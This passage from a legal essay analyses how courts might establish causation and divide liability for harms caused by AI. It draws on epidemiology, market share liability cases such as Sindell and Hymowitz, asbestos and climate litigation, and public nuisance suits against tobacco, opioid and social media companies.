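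Evidence about genetic causes can also help defendants. Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026) cites a 2025 Illinois trial in which a man blamed the heartburn drug Zantac for his colorectal cancer but had not been tested for a genetic mutation. The jury found for the manufacturer.

### Ten thousand cases and no winning claim

The same harm can look very different under the two formulas. Suppose 80% of a population of 10 million use a product that raises the risk of a disease by a quarter, and 0.5% of non-users get the disease.

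| Group | People | Rate | Cases | Cases without the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8 million | 0.625% | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Non-users | 2 million | 0.5% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 10 million | 0.6% | 60,000 | 50,000 |

The population formula gives 0.8 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.8 × 0.25), or one sixth of the 60,000 cases, which is 10,000. But the formula for the exposed gives 0.25/1.25, so each of the 50,000 users who fell ill has only a 20% chance of being one of those 10,000. If all 50,000 sued with no other evidence about their own cases, they would all lose, and the product's maker would owe nothing for $1 billion of damage, assuming $100,000 for each of the 10,000 cases.

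More data would not help, because a larger study would only estimate the 20% more precisely. The biased hiring filter that caused one rejection in six raises the same problem.

The rule can also make a defendant pay too much. If the relative risk were 2.1, the maker would be responsible for about 52% of its users' cases but might have to pay for all of them. At 1.9, it would be responsible for about 47% and might pay for none. Green and colleagues note this criticism. They also note that courts in toxic substance cases had not adopted proportional damages, the solution proposed for the hiring filter. A claim on behalf of a whole community avoids the question of what caused each person's injury, and a New Mexico court has accepted attributable fractions in such a case. Market share liability helps plaintiffs who cannot tell which company made the product, but they still have to prove that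 the product caused their injury.

A relative risk of 1.25 is also hard to establish. Tortini's *Small Relative Risks and Causation* quotes Doll, who wrote in 2002 that researchers were now likely to find relative risks of about 2 or less. A badly chosen comparison group is unlikely to produce a tenfold difference like the one he found for smoking, but it could easily produce a 25% difference, for instance if the users were slightly older or less healthy to begin with. The company can therefore dispute general causation as well.

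### Why the fraction is not the probability of causation

The worked example treats the attributable fraction as the chance that the product caused one person's illness. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999), the epidemiologist Sander Greenland calls this one of the most common errors experts make in court, and says it has entered precedents and legislation. The fraction counts only extra cases, but an exposure can also harm people who would have fallen ill anyway, by making them ill sooner. Greenland and James Robins set out this objection more fully in 2000.

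Suppose 1,000 exposed people all develop a disease by age 80, and without the exposure all of them would still have developed it by 80, but five years later. A study that counted cases at 80 would find a relative risk of 1 and an attributable fraction of zero, even though the exposure harmed all 1,000. Green and colleagues accept this point and add that, for most chronic diseases of adulthood, epidemiologists cannot tell whether an exposure caused new cases or hastened cases that would have occurred anyway.

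Crowding out could easily work this way. An illustrator who would have left the profession in 2032 may leave in 2027 because of AI. Researchers who compared the number of illustrators in 2035 with the number expected without AI would miss the five years of work she lost.

The objection is a strong argument against treating a relative risk of 2 as a minimum, because the probability of causation may exceed 50% even when the fraction is far below 50%. Tortini replies by quoting scientists who endorse the doubling rule, but their endorsement does not by itself answer the point about timing. The objection gives plaintiffs limited help, however, because it shows only that the probability could be higher than the fraction, and they still have the burden of persuading the court that it is. A plaintiff who proves only that an exposure made an illness start earlier may also receive smaller damages.

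An average can also hide large differences in risk between groups. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk for 10% of people with a 1.1-fold risk for the rest. By the usual formula, the attributable fraction is 80% in the first group and 9% in the second. A plaintiff who could prove that she belonged to the first group might win, although she would probably lose on the average for the whole population. If chatbots do serious harm to a small number of vulnerable teenagers and almost none to anyone else, a study of all users would understate the risk to those teenagers, who have the strongest claims.

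### One study at a time, or all the evidence together

Judges disagree about how to screen an expert who relies on many pieces of incomplete evidence. The leading case began in 2007, when Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, sued companies whose products had exposed him to benzene. He had APL, a rare form of AML, which is a family of leukaemias. Scientists agreed that benzene causes AML, but few studies had looked at APL separately. His expert, the toxicologist Martyn Smith, estimated that a conclusive study would need hundreds of thousands of heavily exposed workers.

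Smith combined five kinds of evidence instead. Benzene was an established cause of AML. The types of AML appeared to share an origin. Benzene damaged chromosomes in bone marrow in the way that leads to leukaemia. It also blocked an enzyme that is blocked by some cancer drugs known to cause APL as a side effect. A small number of studies had found APL among exposed workers. Smith weighed this evidence using nine considerations that Hill had proposed in 1965, such as the strength and consistency of an association, its timing and whether larger doses do more harm.

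The trial judge found a weakness in each part of the evidence and excluded the testimony. Chief Judge Lynch (2011) reversed that decision in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group*. She wrote that the judge had treated the evidence "atomistically", as if each part had to prove causation alone, when Smith had argued that benzene best explained all the parts together. Reasonable scientists disagreed about several parts, and she thought a jury should decide between them. She accepted that a judge can exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too wide.

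The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in January 2012. Lasker's guide for defence lawyers, *Manning the Daubert gate*, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers hoped the decision would reshape the law on toxic exposure. Opponents mainly worry that an expert can add up weak studies and call it "weighing all the evidence", and that nobody can check the expert's judgement. Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had said in 1996 that regulators reasonably use this method because they aim to prevent harm and need less proof than a court does.

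The 2023 amendment favours the critics. Lynch treated a weak factual basis as mainly a matter for the jury, an approach the amendment's drafters rejected. But the amendment does not forbid experts from combining evidence, and Lynch also found Smith's method sound. A plaintiff with an AI claim will probably need to combine short experiments, usage records and the company's own research, because none of these is likely to prove causation alone.

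Milward's case went back to the trial court on specific causation but never reached a jury. In *Milward v. Rust-Oleum Corporation*, Chief Judge Howard (2016) upheld a ruling that ended it. An expert had estimated Milward's exposure at 25.6 ppm-years, a measure that combines concentration and time. One study had found a higher risk of APL above 8 ppm-years, while another had found no increase in leukaemia below 40. Milward's medical expert, Sheila Butler, relied on favourable studies, admitted that others disagreed and said she did not intend to weigh the conflicting studies against each other.

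Butler had also tried a process of elimination, ruling out causes such as smoking and obesity. But 70% to 80% of APL cases have no known cause, so ruling out other known causes did not show that benzene was the likely one. Depression and loneliness present the same difficulty, because a person can become depressed without a known cause.

### AI as an exposure

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying AI with methods from air pollution research. It distinguishes personal exposure, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice, from ambient exposure, such as seeing a news feed ranked by an algorithm or having an insurance claim assessed by one. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT can still have high ambient exposure. Unlike air pollution, AI may also benefit people, and moderate exposure could help while high exposure does harm.

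They compare most existing experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal. A typical experiment gives people one task and measures the result soon afterwards, which can reveal a mechanism but not the effects of years of use. They also say that no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes, and that the companies hold much of the data researchers would need. So for most of the harms at issue, nobody can supply a relative risk to put into the formulas.

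Three features of AI make that number hard to estimate. The first is that almost everyone has some exposure. In a survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues use, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, and the people who rarely or never used it were more often older, poorer and less educated. These people also have ambient exposure, so they are not a true control group. Suppose the rate of some harm would be 10% without AI, and is 12% among people with only ambient exposure and 13% among chatbot users. A study comparing users with non-users would find a relative risk of 1.08 and attribute about 8% of the users' cases to AI. The true share would be 3/13, or 23%.

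Another difficulty is that one person's use of AI affects other people, and most statistical methods assume that it doesn't. A trial might give an image generator to half the illustrators in a city. If they each gain five commissions at the expense of the other half, the trial will show a difference of ten per illustrator, although the total number of commissions has not changed. If the generator instead drives down prices for everybody, both groups may lose equally and the trial will show no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing whole schools, towns or markets, but they then need a large number of schools, towns or markets.

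The models also change faster than researchers can finish studying them. Parikh and colleagues sketch a study that would follow teenagers without depression for 12 months, record their chatbot use and count new cases. The developer could replace the model several times in that period, and a defendant could then argue that the study covered a different product from the one the plaintiff used. Even two people using the same model may have different exposures, because it adapts to each of them.

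### Studies that could still work

Researchers can run experiments on people more easily with AI tools than with suspected poisons. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that ethical limits prevent experiments that expose people to suspected poisons, so most studies of human exposure rely on observation. AI tools have benefits and people already choose to use them, so researchers can often give a tool to some people at random, or ask some people to stop using it.

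Researchers can also use a staggered rollout, in which different groups get a product at different times. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant gradually. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The same design can detect harm. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared US colleges that got Facebook at different dates in the 2000s and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. Because most students on a campus got access together, the comparison also captured some of the effects that users had on one another. However, the Facebook study was published more than fifteen years after the rollout, and the customer support assistant ran on GPT-3, which was several generations old by the time that study was published.

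An outage removes a product from all its users at once, and its timing usually has nothing to do with them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025), found that share trading fell when ChatGPT went down, particularly in companies that had just been in the news. This is good evidence that investors were using it to trade. But an outage lasts for hours, which is too short for someone to recover a skill or friendship lost over years. Studies of outages are therefore much better at detecting dependence than accumulated damage.

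Experiments that randomly assign people to use social media less come closest to a clinical trial. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 US election, some for six weeks and others for one. Compared with the one-week break, the six-week break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. These effects are small, and they don't include any benefit a person would get if everyone else stopped too.

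METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a smaller trial in 2025. It randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Courts should therefore be wary of relying on users' own accounts of how AI has affected them. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, the results pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable because many programmers did not want to work without AI. Reduction trials may become harder to run as the question becomes more important.

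A trial can also be limited by what it leaves to participants' choice. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so the trial cannot show that heavy use caused these differences.

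A good trial could establish general causation and still leave each user without a claim. Suppose 5% of people score above the cut-off on a depression scale, scores follow a normal distribution, and a product raises everyone's score by 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the Facebook effect. About 5.65% would then score above the cut-off. Among 100 million users, that is about 650,000 extra cases, but the relative risk is only 1.13, and the attributable fraction among users is about 12%.

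## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

A claimant who proves that AI caused her loss still has to show whose AI it was. Suppose a small travel magazine closes after AI-written guides push it down the search results, and the publisher convinces a judge that this is why readers left. Hundreds of websites posted the guides, using models from several developers, and nothing on the pages shows which model wrote what. Any developer the publisher sues can blame the other developers' models.

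### Why the but-for test fails

Under the but-for test, a defendant caused a loss only if the loss would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The test fails when there are more contributors than were needed to cause the harm. Suppose the magazine could have survived 70,000 synthetic guides but no more, and three developers' models wrote 40,000 each. Removing any one developer's guides would still have left 80,000, enough to close the magazine. No developer is therefore a but-for cause, although the three together caused the closure. If a thousand models had written 120 guides each, removing one model's guides would have made no detectable difference.

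Courts have partial answers to this. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. US judges let a jury treat a carelessly lit fire as a substantial factor, meaning it contributed materially to the loss, even though the house would have burned anyway. The original version of this rule doesn't cover the three developers, because none of them wrote enough guides on its own to close the magazine. A newer restatement of American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, also covers causes that are sufficient only in combination.

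British judges use a similar idea called material contribution. In a 1956 case, a foundry worker had breathed silica dust, only some of which came from his employer's breach of duty. The employer was liable because the dust from the breach had contributed materially to his lung disease. Lord Phillips explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) that the employer paid for the whole disease, but that later courts have divided the damages when a disease gets worse with each dose. A judge could divide in this way some of the harms AI can cause, such as an illustrator's lost commissions, but not others, such as the closure of a magazine.

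Material contribution assumes that every contributor caused part of the damage. Sometimes only one did, and nobody can tell which. For example, a restaurant owner may be unable to show which of ten models wrote the fabricated food poisoning story that ruined the business. Courts have developed separate rules for this problem, starting with a case about a hunting accident.

### From two hunters to two hundred drug companies

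In November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with two other men. Both fired at a bird that had flown between them and Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. They used the same kind of gun and size of shot, so each was about 50% likely to have fired the pellet. Under the preponderance standard, neither would have been liable. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of persuasion to the hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can". Neither could, so each was liable for all the damages.

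A plaintiff who relies on this rule must still prove that every defendant acted wrongfully and that one of them caused the injury. Normally, everyone who might have caused it must also be in court. A California fencer injured by a defective sabre later lost because he could not prove that both defendants had acted wrongfully. Somebody had mixed the sabre up with others, and he could not tell which of the two manufacturers had made it. Only one of them had sold a defective sabre, so both won. Two AI developers could win in the same way if one had taken proper precautions and the other had not.

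In Judith Sindell's case, about 200 companies could have made the DES her mother took. Doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages until 1971. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but the cancer took at least ten or twelve years to appear. By then, most daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken, because every company used the same formula and pharmacists dispensed whichever brand they had in stock.

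In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell argued that the drug companies had acted together by relying on one another's tests and marketing methods. The Supreme Court of California rejected this argument because companies in most industries learn from their competitors. AI developers also borrow each other's methods, and under this reasoning that alone would not make them responsible for each other's products. The court also refused to apply unchanged the rule from *Summers v. Tice*, a hunting case in which each negligent shooter had to prove he had not caused the injury, because only five companies remained in the appeal and perhaps none of them had made the pills Sindell's mother took.

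The court instead created market share liability, by four votes to three. If a plaintiff sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each company must pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market unless it proves that it could not have made the pills that harmed her. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. The plaintiff must still prove that DES injured her and that the companies acted wrongfully in selling it, and it must not be her fault that she cannot identify the maker. The Supreme Court of California did not define a substantial share, but it decided in 1985 that 10% was too little.

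The majority's argument for fairness requires many cases. Suppose 100 women each lose $1 million, and one company sold a fifth of the pills. With perfect records, it would pay full damages in about 20 cases, or $20 million. Without records, it would pay a fifth of the damages in all 100 cases, which is also $20 million. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay a woman it had very probably not harmed. He is right about her case, but the company's total payment would still roughly match the harm it caused, provided that every company's pills were equally dangerous.

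New York went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). Nearly 500 similar claims were pending in the state, and its highest court wanted one rule that would work for all of them. The court based each company's share of the damages on national sales of DES for use in pregnancy, and held that a company that sold it for this purpose must pay even if it can prove that it did not make a particular woman's pills. The judges thought a company should not escape liability merely because its pills had a memorable shape. On this view, companies pay for the risk they created for the public, not for the injury to one person. The plaintiff must still show that DES harmed her and that she cannot identify the maker.

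The New York judges called DES "a singular case". They stressed that the products were identical, that the injuries took years to appear, and that state legislators had given people a year to bring expired claims. One judge, Mollen, accepted dividing liability by market share but objected to barring companies from proving they had not caused a plaintiff's injury, which no other state had done.

### Who pays for the missing companies

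Suppose four companies have 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of a market. Their identical products have caused $100 million of damage, and the claimants sue only the two largest. How much those two must pay depends on whether they also have to cover the other companies' shares. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the full amount from any liable company, which must then try to recover part of it from the others.

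| Rule | 50% company pays | 30% company pays | Claimants receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its market share | $50 million | $30 million | $80 million |
| Shares scaled up to cover the absent companies | $62.5 million | $37.5 million | $100 million |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $100 million | Up to $100 million | $100 million |

New York and California limit each company's liability to its market share. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California rejected the other two rules because they would make companies pay for injuries that other companies' pills had caused. The claimants in the example therefore lose $20 million.

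Washington State courts instead presume that the companies before them have equal shares adding up to 100%, and each company can then prove that its share is smaller. If the 30% company proved its share, the 50% company could not, and nobody proved the shares of the absent companies, the 30% company would pay $30 million and the 50% company would pay $70 million. This gives companies a good reason to keep sales records.

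*Brown* also stopped plaintiffs from using market shares to prove fraud, because fraud depends on what each company knew and said. Someone who accused several AI developers of lying about their products would probably need separate evidence against each.

### Asbestos and the British compromise

Asbestos causes almost all cases of mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Many victims had breathed in asbestos fibres while working for several employers, and scientists could not tell which employer's fibres had started the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let these workers sue any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased their risk.

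The worker must still prove the employer's breach of duty, the increase in risk and the disease. It must also be impossible to show which exposure caused the disease, and the other possible causes must have worked in the same way. In an earlier case, a doctor negligently gave a premature baby too much oxygen, and the baby developed an eye disease. The baby also had four other conditions that could have caused the disease. The House of Lords refused to treat the extra risk from the oxygen as proof of causation.

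This condition would defeat many AI claims. If a newspaper knows that synthetic articles drove away its readers but not whose model wrote them, its case resembles *Fairchild*. If it cannot rule out that its new paywall or a search engine change drove them away instead, its case is more like the baby's.

*Fairchild* left open how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords considered a worker who had been exposed to asbestos at two companies and then while self-employed. One company was insolvent, and the other, Corus, did not want to pay all the damages. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that an employer liable only because it created a risk should pay only for its share of that risk. Under this rule, victims bear the loss when an employer goes bankrupt. Another worker in the same appeal, Mr Patterson, had spent about 83% of his period of exposure with two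 employers who, like their insurers, were now insolvent. If the judges had measured risk by length of exposure, his family could have collected only about 17% of the damages.

Parliament reversed this part of the decision within three months. Under the *Compensation Act 2006*, a victim of mesothelioma can recover full damages from any liable employer, which can then claim contributions from the others. The Act covers no other disease. At Work Partnership reports that in 2016 the Court of Appeal extended *Fairchild* to lung cancer caused by asbestos. But each employer had to pay only its share, so the claimant recovered only part of his damages.

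The rule for mesothelioma now helps claimants much more than a doubling test would. In *Sienkiewicz*, an employer had added only 18% to the asbestos that Enid Costello would have breathed from the general atmosphere. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the share of her risk attributable to the employer was 0.18/1.18, or about 15%. The employer argued that it should not be liable unless it had more than doubled her exposure. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument and left the employer liable for full damages.

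### Measuring an AI developer's share

In *Sindell*, the court counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriages. Even with a product that well defined, lawyers in California argued for years about market shares before settling on national figures. In a case about AI, the parties would first have to agree on what to count.

In a hypothetical market with three developers, one runs a free chatbot, another sells subscriptions to businesses, and the third offers a cheap model that websites use to produce articles in bulk.

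| Developer | Share of users | Share of generated text | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | 60% | 25% | 30% |
| Business subscriptions | 30% | 25% | 55% |
| Cheap bulk text | 10% | 50% | 15% |

If the damages were $100 million, the bulk-text developer would owe $10 million if they were divided by number of users, $50 million if by amount of text, and $15 million if by revenue. Each company would argue for the measure that gave it the smallest share. The best measure depends on the harm. For polluted search results, it would be the amount of published text, since private emails and computer code do not mislead people who search the web. For loneliness, hours of conversation would be better. Revenue is probably the easiest to check, but it misses a company that gives its model away.

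Dividing damages by market share, even when it is measured in the right unit, gives the wrong answer if some products are more dangerous than others. In the earlier example of four companies with 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of a market, suppose one of the 10% companies sells a product five times as dangerous per unit as the rest. Multiplying its share by five gives a total risk of 50 + 30 + 50 + 10 = 140 units. That company caused 50/140, or about 36%, of the damage but would pay only 10%. The largest company also caused about 36% but would pay 50%.

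Differences between products were not a concern with DES, because every company used the same formula. AI models differ in their training data, their accuracy and the requests they refuse. A business that builds an app on a model can change the model's behaviour with instructions or further training. One developer's products may therefore differ from one another as much as two competitors' products do.

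Wisconsin's rule for DES might suit AI better. Its courts hold each company liable in proportion to the risk it created for the plaintiff, so a jury can consider how the products differed as well as how much each company sold. The New York judges called this the most refined approach but thought it would take too long to apply in hundreds of cases.

### The case for market share liability

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market share liability suits AI because a few very large companies dominate the industry, their models use similar methods, and some of the damage may not appear for years, as with AI-assisted gene editing and some uses of facial recognition. She also thinks that companies that learn from each other's products and follow the same safety standards share some responsibility when a flawed product reaches the market. She adds that market share liability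 would encourage developers to track what they release.

Market concentration is a strong point in an AI claimant's favour, because she might cover most of the market by suing five or six companies. DES claimants faced about 200, many of which had closed. In 1972, a federal judge suggested a rule even more favourable to claimants, in a case about 13 children injured by blasting caps from unidentified makers. Six manufacturers made up almost the whole American industry and had left some safety work to their trade association. The judge thought all six might be liable if one of them had probably made the caps. However, the children's cases later moved to other courts, and none of the judgments that followed relied on this theory.

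Developers would have more reason to keep better records under California's version of the rule than under New York's. In California, a developer could use logs or a hidden watermark to show that its model did not write a harmful article, but the same evidence would not help it in New York.

Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply market share liability to products other than DES, mainly because those products were not interchangeable. (A California court accepted a looser form of shared contribution in a lead paint case, but as part of a public nuisance claim.) Interchangeability is a serious problem for her proposal too, because "similar methods" is a much weaker condition than an identical formula, and two models built with similar methods can differ greatly in how often they produce harmful output.

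Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model, alter it and run it privately. Nobody knows how much text these copies produce. Without that figure, a court cannot calculate the total market or any developer's share of it. Suppose researchers could show that open-weight models produced 40% of the harmful text. If claimants could not sue the developers of those models, they would recover at most 60% of their losses under the California rule. If claimants could sue them, the court would have to decide whether a developer should pay for harm from a copy whose safeguards someone else had removed.

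Market-share liability also cannot divide a loss among a developer, the business that built an app on its model and the person who typed the prompt. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) discusses placing liability on the developer as a way to make group claims easier. This would avoid having to divide the loss, but the developer might have to pay for misuse it could not have prevented.

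### A contributor of 0.38%

Climate litigation avoids the problem of identifying one culprit, because every emitter contributes to the same warming. The difficulty is that each contribution is small. Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a glacial lake. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, arguing that its emissions had helped melt the glacier and made a flood more likely.

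Lliuya asked RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his house, in proportion to its share of global emissions. According to CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, he reduced the alleged share from 0.47% to 0.38% during the case. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts the amount he sought at roughly €17,000. He relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners act against interference with their property without proving that anyone was careless.

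A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016 because it did not accept that RWE had caused the danger. The appeal court in Hamm disagreed and decided to hear evidence. Baker McKenzie's *Germany milestone decision gives a tailwind to climate lawsuits against companies* (2025) explains that the judges thought Lliuya might be able to prove a causal chain from RWE's emissions to his house. They also thought RWE could be liable even if it had complied with public law.

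In May 2025 the Hamm court accepted that a large emitter can in principle be required to pay for protection in proportion to its emissions. But it dismissed Lliuya's appeal because the danger to his house was too small. The court's experts put the probability of a flood reaching the house at about 1% over the next 30 years. The judges therefore had no reason to decide whether RWE's emissions had contributed to the danger, according to a company statement quoted in GlobalCapital's *Climate litigation risk rises after German verdict on RWE*.

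The ruling helps claimants who face many small contributors, because the judges did not consider 0.38% too small a share to matter. But the court did not test the scientific evidence against RWE, and courts in other countries do not have to follow the ruling. The case also concerned a threat to a house, whereas nobody owns the reliability of public information. Small shares may be less of an obstacle in AI cases, because a leading developer probably has far more than 0.38% of its market.

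### Tracing damage to one company

Scientists can now estimate the damage from one company's emissions. Callahan and Mankin did this for 111 large producers of fossil fuels and cement in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (*Nature*, 2025). They used a climate model to simulate global temperatures with all emissions and then without one company's. From the difference, they estimated how much hotter the five hottest days of the year became in each region, and then how that extra heat affected economic growth.

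They found that extreme heat linked to the 111 companies' emissions cost the world economy about $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020. Chevron's emissions, including those from fuel its customers burned, very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of that loss. The high estimate is more than four times the low one, and most claimants would still need evidence of their own losses. But the method can estimate the losses that would not have occurred but for one company's emissions. Vermont and New York have also passed laws that charge fossil fuel companies based on their share of emissions, without requiring each victim to sue.

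An equivalent study of synthetic news would start with how many articles each model had written and where people published them. Researchers would then have to estimate how many people read the articles, how their beliefs or purchases changed, and how much harm those changes caused. They would need data from developers to count the articles and from search engines and social media companies to estimate readership. The effect on readers would be the hardest to estimate. Researchers cannot add up articles as they add up tonnes of carbon dioxide, because one false story about a bank could do more damage than a million ordinary product descriptions.

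Courts would have to decide what would have happened without the developer. Callahan and Mankin removed one company's emissions, such as Chevron's, and left everyone else's unchanged, although other companies would probably have sold more fuel if Chevron had sold none. AI users can switch to another model in minutes. Suppose one developer's model wrote half of all synthetic articles, and competitors' models would have written 80% of those if it had not existed. Without that developer, the total would have been only 10% lower. A judge who applied the but-for test strictly would hold the developer responsible for 10% of the articles, while one who followed *Sindell* would make it pay for 50%.

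## Public nuisance as proof of harm to a community

A government can sometimes avoid the doubling requirement and the problem of dividing responsibility by suing over harm to a whole community. Lawyers call this claim public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Governments traditionally brought it over blocked roads, foul smoke and polluted rivers. In August 2026, a judge in New Mexico applied it to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and ordered the company to pay $567 million because its platforms had contributed to poor mental health and sexual exploitation among the state's teenagers.

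### One claim about a public right

A public right belongs to the community as a whole, so harm to many people's private rights is not necessarily a public nuisance. In the Meta case, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid quoted a standard example in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). If pollution stops a hundred landowners from using a stream's water on their land, each has a private loss, but there is no public nuisance. But if the pollution kills the fish in a navigable stream, everyone loses the right to fish there, and the government can sue.

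In the earlier example, a product caused 10,000 illnesses, but none of the sick users had a winning claim. A state suing the company for public nuisance would have to prove that the product had made the illness more common, that the increase interfered unreasonably with a public right, and that the company was a cause of it. The state would still have to prove general causation, but it wouldn't have to identify the 10,000 or prove specific causation for anyone.

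The test for whether the company contributed to the harm is also looser. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, which guided Biedscheid, the conduct must have contributed to the harm and been "reasonably connected as a significant link" to it, but other causes may have contributed too. The but-for requirement, that the harm would not have happened without the conduct, is optional wording in the instruction. Biedscheid asked whether Meta was a substantial factor, so it did not matter whether teenagers would have been just as unhappy with only TikTok and YouTube.

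A government that sues for public nuisance usually cannot claim damages for the public's past losses, but it can ask for abatement, an order that stops the nuisance or makes the defendant pay to clean up its effects. New Mexico's nuisance statute does not allow damages at all, and California does not let a public body recover money it has already spent on cleanup. Under the common law, private people can claim damages only for a special injury, one different in kind from everyone else's. A judge can act before any harm occurs, but in New Mexico the harm must be highly probable, which would rule out most long-range predictions about AI.

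### Tobacco, lead paint and opioids

In the 1990s, American states sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. Public nuisance was one of several claims, and a federal judge in Texas dismissed it in 1997. The companies settled with 46 states in 1998 for at least $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement showed how much money states could get by suing together, but it did not resolve whether selling cigarettes was a public nuisance.

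Courts then split over lead paint, which can damage children's brains. In 2008 the Rhode Island Supreme Court threw out a verdict against paint companies. It reasoned that a child's right not to be poisoned at home was private, and that the companies no longer controlled the paint by the time it did harm.

In *People v. ConAgra*, California's courts held lead paint companies liable for a public nuisance without proof of whose paint was on which wall. Ten cities and counties had sued the companies for promoting the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies argued that each should be liable only in proportion to its contribution. In 2017 an appeals court answered that "proportionality is not a causation issue" and that a company was liable if its wrongful promotion was a substantial factor in creating the nuisance. The court also approved a fund that the companies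 would pay into before the clean-up began, but limited it to houses built before 1951, which reduced it from $1.15 billion to about $409 million. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

Governments lost opioid nuisance cases in two state supreme courts. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the state's addiction crisis, though the company had sold only about 3% of the state's prescription opioids. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the order in 2021, holding that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that the company did not control the drugs after selling them, and that nuisance law could make manufacturers liable forever. In Ohio, two counties won $650 million from pharmacy chains on a nuisance claim, but in 2024 the state's supreme court held that a product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over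 the sale of products.

Other courts have been more receptive. Biedscheid relied on a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court held that West Virginia law would let a judge order opioid distributors to pay into an abatement fund. Companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion in opioid settlements nationwide. Plaintiffs with the same evidence can therefore win a large sum in one state and nothing in another, and a large settlement doesn't mean the legal theory would have survived an appeal.

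### Oil companies at the Supreme Court

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies Suncor and ExxonMobil in 2018. They want the companies to pay part of the cost of wildfires, floods and other damage that climate change has made worse, and accuse them of misleading the public about the danger. Dozens of other local and state governments have filed similar suits. None had reached trial by August 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Boulder, Colorado, and Big Oil Prepare for High-Stakes Clash in Supreme Court*, so no American court has yet tested their evidence of causation.

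Colorado's highest court let the Boulder case continue, reasoning that Boulder wanted compensation and was not trying to regulate emissions. The Center for Climate Integrity, an advocacy group that favours such suits, quotes this passage in its guide *Boulder and Exxon's coming Supreme Court clash, explained*. The companies then went to the US Supreme Court, which heard the argument on 5 October 2026. According to SCOTUSblog's *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, the questions are whether federal law rules out state claims over the effects of interstate and international emissions, and whether the Supreme Court has jurisdiction to hear the case.

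Most of the justices seemed sceptical of Boulder, according to Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026). Justice Kavanaugh said earlier cases had made interstate air and water pollution a federal matter. He also worried that any manufacturer or business could become a defendant, according to *Supreme Court weighs local governments' climate change lawsuits* (Whitehurst and Daly, 2026). But the companies faced hard questions too. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency was disclaiming its power over greenhouse gases, and wondered whether that left nobody able to sue. Justice Jackson suggested waiting until the state courts had finished.

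Justice Alito did not take part, so the Court could tie, which would leave the Colorado decision in place. The justices will probably rule by the end of June 2027.

In one exchange, Justice Kagan called the climate suits "Chapter 3", after tobacco and opioids. Kannon Shanmugam, the oil companies' lawyer, called them "a different book" because the harms "are diffused nationwide and indeed worldwide". On this view, the more widely a company spreads its harm, the weaker any one state's claim becomes. AI developers could make the same argument. But the oil companies also rely on the Clean Air Act and on decades of cases about interstate pollution. If the companies win on those grounds, the ruling may do little for AI developers, because Congress has passed no comparable statute for AI.

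### How New Mexico proved its case against Meta

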